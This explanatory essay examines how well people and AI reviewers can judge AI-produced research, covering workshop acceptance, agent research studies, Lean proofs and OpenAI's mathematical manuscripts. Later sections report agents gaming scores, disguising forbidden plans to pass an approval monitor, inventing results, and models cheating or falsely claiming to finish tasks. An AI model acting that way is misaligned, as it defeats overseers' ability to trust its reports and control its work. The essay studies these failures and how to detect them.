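The workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70% chance, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was accepted (1 − 0.3³) and a 22% chance that no more than one was. One success in three is therefore unremarkable for this workshop. The three papers were also selected from a larger batch. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team's technical report, the system proposed about forty ideas. People chose three of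 them, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscripts, without editing the text or code. The acceptance shows that the system can produce a paper that passes review, but because of this selection, it doesn't show how often the system does so.

The team found more problems in the successful paper than the referees did. The paper tested whether a penalty added during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of things it has learned, and reported that it doesn't. The team examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test examples. A network may answer examples it has already seen from memory, so a real benefit on new ones might not have shown up in the test. The paper also had a caption with a wrong interpretation of its graph, and another graph that contradicted a claim in the text.

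The description of the method was also misleading. A reader might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory), when it applied to the representation of each input. One of the two referees whose reports the team printed made this mistake, gave the paper a 7 and reported confidence in the review. No referee could have found the overlap without the code, but the contradictory graph was in the paper, and neither printed report mentions it.

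Lu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer, whose scores for the system's papers rose as the underlying language models improved. The AI reviewer distinguished accepted from rejected conference papers about as well as human reviewers did, but it was much more lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. The rising scores may well reflect better papers, but the reviewer's approval of any one paper is weak evidence that the paper is good.

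### Experts judge answers to their own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the original submission to grade the agent's paper. Because the submissions were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The judges knew the questions well, having spent months on them. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using Claude Opus 4.8, and separate funds for computing.

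The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. But they abandoned promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data and concluded that no such method could work, which the judge called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

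People who work on AI had predicted this pattern poorly. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human judges later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at recognising poor research than at improving it, but they can't be sure, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good on two bad papers.

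The human judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could have lowered the scores by a point or so, but it probably doesn't explain why they were so low. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in much the same ways. Both developers have since released newer models.

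### Judging by measured results

Expert opinion matters less when a test can measure whether the research worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, they had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of small language models. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It proposed a training method, applied it and received a score based on several benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

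(score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.80 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on just one benchmark.

An agent that tries many methods will find some that score well by luck. The best method for each behaviour was chosen from roughly 150. If all 150 were equally good, random noise would put the winner's score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours. They then tested a leading method for each behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke that behaviour, and it nearly always helped.

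The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the comparison was uneven. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could keep trying for up to two days.

Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases. The agents ran on the same model, so it may have overlooked tricks that another model or a person would notice.

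### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics allows a stricter test. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a vast amount of computer calculation. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't certify all the calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

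By then Hales had begun to rewrite the whole proof in a form a computer could check. He and his colleagues finished in 2014 and described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017).

To produce such a proof, somebody writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, every step has been checked, including routine calculations that a referee might skim because they look right and parts that nobody has read.

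A proof checker can't determine whether the formal theorem is the one the mathematician intended. Lean, for instance, defines 1/0 as 0. Suppose a problem asks for a number *n* from 0, 1, 2 and so on such that 1/*n* is smaller than every positive number. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but if the Lean version doesn't exclude zero, *n* = 0 is a valid answer, and a correct proof would answer the wrong question. A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though this usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

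A formal check doesn't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions that the owner of a website listing the problems didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Lean proofs of all ten would not have exposed the mistake.

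AI-written proofs can be very hard to judge without a formal check. In early 2026, a team of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions they had kept secret. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Mohammed Abouzaid, a team member, explains part of the difficulty in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The models made mistakes that nobody who understood the terms would make, so a referee's sense of where people usually go wrong was less useful.

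Formal proofs used to take years, but AI systems may be making them much faster to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

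### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Readers can use that figure to get some idea of how often the model failed. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

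Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math papers came with a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. It isn't clear who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

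One day is far less than the two years or more that journals take, on average, to retract a paper. But the 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, are only those with problems that somebody found almost at once, so the true error rate is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mostly about the results without a Lean proof.

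Even a correct proof takes time to assess. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Lean can verify such a proof, but other mathematicians can't build on its ideas until somebody explains them.

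Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That order would have been better because mathematicians could have started by asking what the results mean instead of checking for sign errors.

### More papers than people can read

OpenAI said the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If two specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 28 person-years.

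Conferences already have a similar problem with the papers people submit. Submissions to ICML doubled about every 19 months between 2023 and 2026. At three reviews per paper, the 2026 submissions would need about 74,000 reviews. AI writing tools probably account for some of the growth, but machine learning has also attracted many more researchers, and the totals don't separate the two.

Busy referees can miss faults that would take a minute to check. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had found about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, around 1% of the papers it scanned. The company benefits from publicising such cases, but anyone can check its examples by searching for the cited works. An invented citation suggests that neither the authors nor the referees looked up the source, though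 it doesn't make the paper's results false.

Software can easily catch references that don't exist, but other citation errors are harder to detect. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the company's system credited a well-known type of neural network to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who described it in 1997. Both works exist, so a reader has to know or check what they contain to notice the error.

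### Is judging research easier than doing it?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Many plans for overseeing AI research depend on this being true.

Evidence from human science supports Leike if "easier" means "takes less work". A referee spends hours on a paper that took months to produce. But referees in the planted-error trials missed about two thirds of the major errors, and a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Referees save much of the work by checking less. Checking an experiment reliably can take more work than the experiment did, since replications often need much larger samples.

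John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is not generally easier than producing. Computer science supports him with clear examples, such as the fact that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Fabricated research is similarly difficult to check in practice. The person who invents a dataset knows what is false, while a checker has to become suspicious and then look in the right place. Almost none of Diederik Stapel's 70 co-authors noticed anything odd about his fabricated data.

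Wentworth's argument rules out a general law that checking is easier than doing the work, but it can be much easier in particular cases. Running a finished Lean proof through the checker, for example, is far easier than finding the proof. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also noticed faults that the agents failed to repair. This is some evidence for Leike's view, provided the reviewers can also recognise good work.

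Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) helps in deciding which research to trust AI systems with. He separates empirical research, whose results people can measure, from conceptual research (such as arguments about how a future system would behave), which is much harder to score. The few studies of AI systems doing research fit this distinction. Agents did well when benchmarks measured their success, and badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question.

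The evidence on human science suggests that the distinction applies to individual claims more than to whole fields. Referees of journal papers and grant proposals don't seem to agree more in fields with more measurable results. Researchers can also satisfy a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure, for example by trying several analyses to get a p-value below .05. The unseen benchmark in the study by Chen and colleagues was valuable because the agents couldn't optimize for it.

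Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that even empirical safety research depends on judgements that are hard to check. An experiment can show how a model behaves in a test, but somebody then has to judge how it would behave when it could do serious harm, which nobody can safely test. In most of science, people can correct a bad judgement later, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". A developer that wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may be unable to correct the mistake.

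### What changes when the researcher is a machine

Referees' tendency to trust plausible work could become a bigger problem when AI systems do the research. Developers train language models partly on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors that survive this training will tend to be the ones people don't notice. A system that builds on its own results can also extend a mistake much faster than people can check it. OpenAI's sign error had reached two further manuscripts before publication.

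AI research can also leave a much better record than human research. The committee that investigated Jan Hendrik Schön had almost no raw data, but Kirgis and colleagues could read the agents' exchanges with the model and all the code they had saved. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent had caught all five. Chen and colleagues required a written description of each method before training and froze the description, much like a preregistration. A monitor then rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description.

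Repeating the work is also cheaper when AI agents do it. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A laboratory could give an agent the same question twenty times and see how often the conclusion changed. This works for research done entirely on a computer, but a drug trial designed by an AI system would still need patients.

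Twenty runs of one model are less informative than twenty independent researchers. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding that a system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of a model also share their training. Using different models helps only partly, because they tend to miss the same hard-to-find errors.

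An AI system might also mislead its checkers on purpose, as some human researchers do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both. The testers could recognise these deceptions because they knew the tasks were impossible. Someone supervising real research usually wouldn't know that. The agents that cheated in the study by Chen and colleagues were also easy to catch, since some wrote out their plans to deceive the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

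Bowkis and colleagues propose testing for this directly by telling an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, then counting how many of the errors reviewers with AI help can find. This would be harder than the planted-error trials, in which nobody chose the errors to escape notice.
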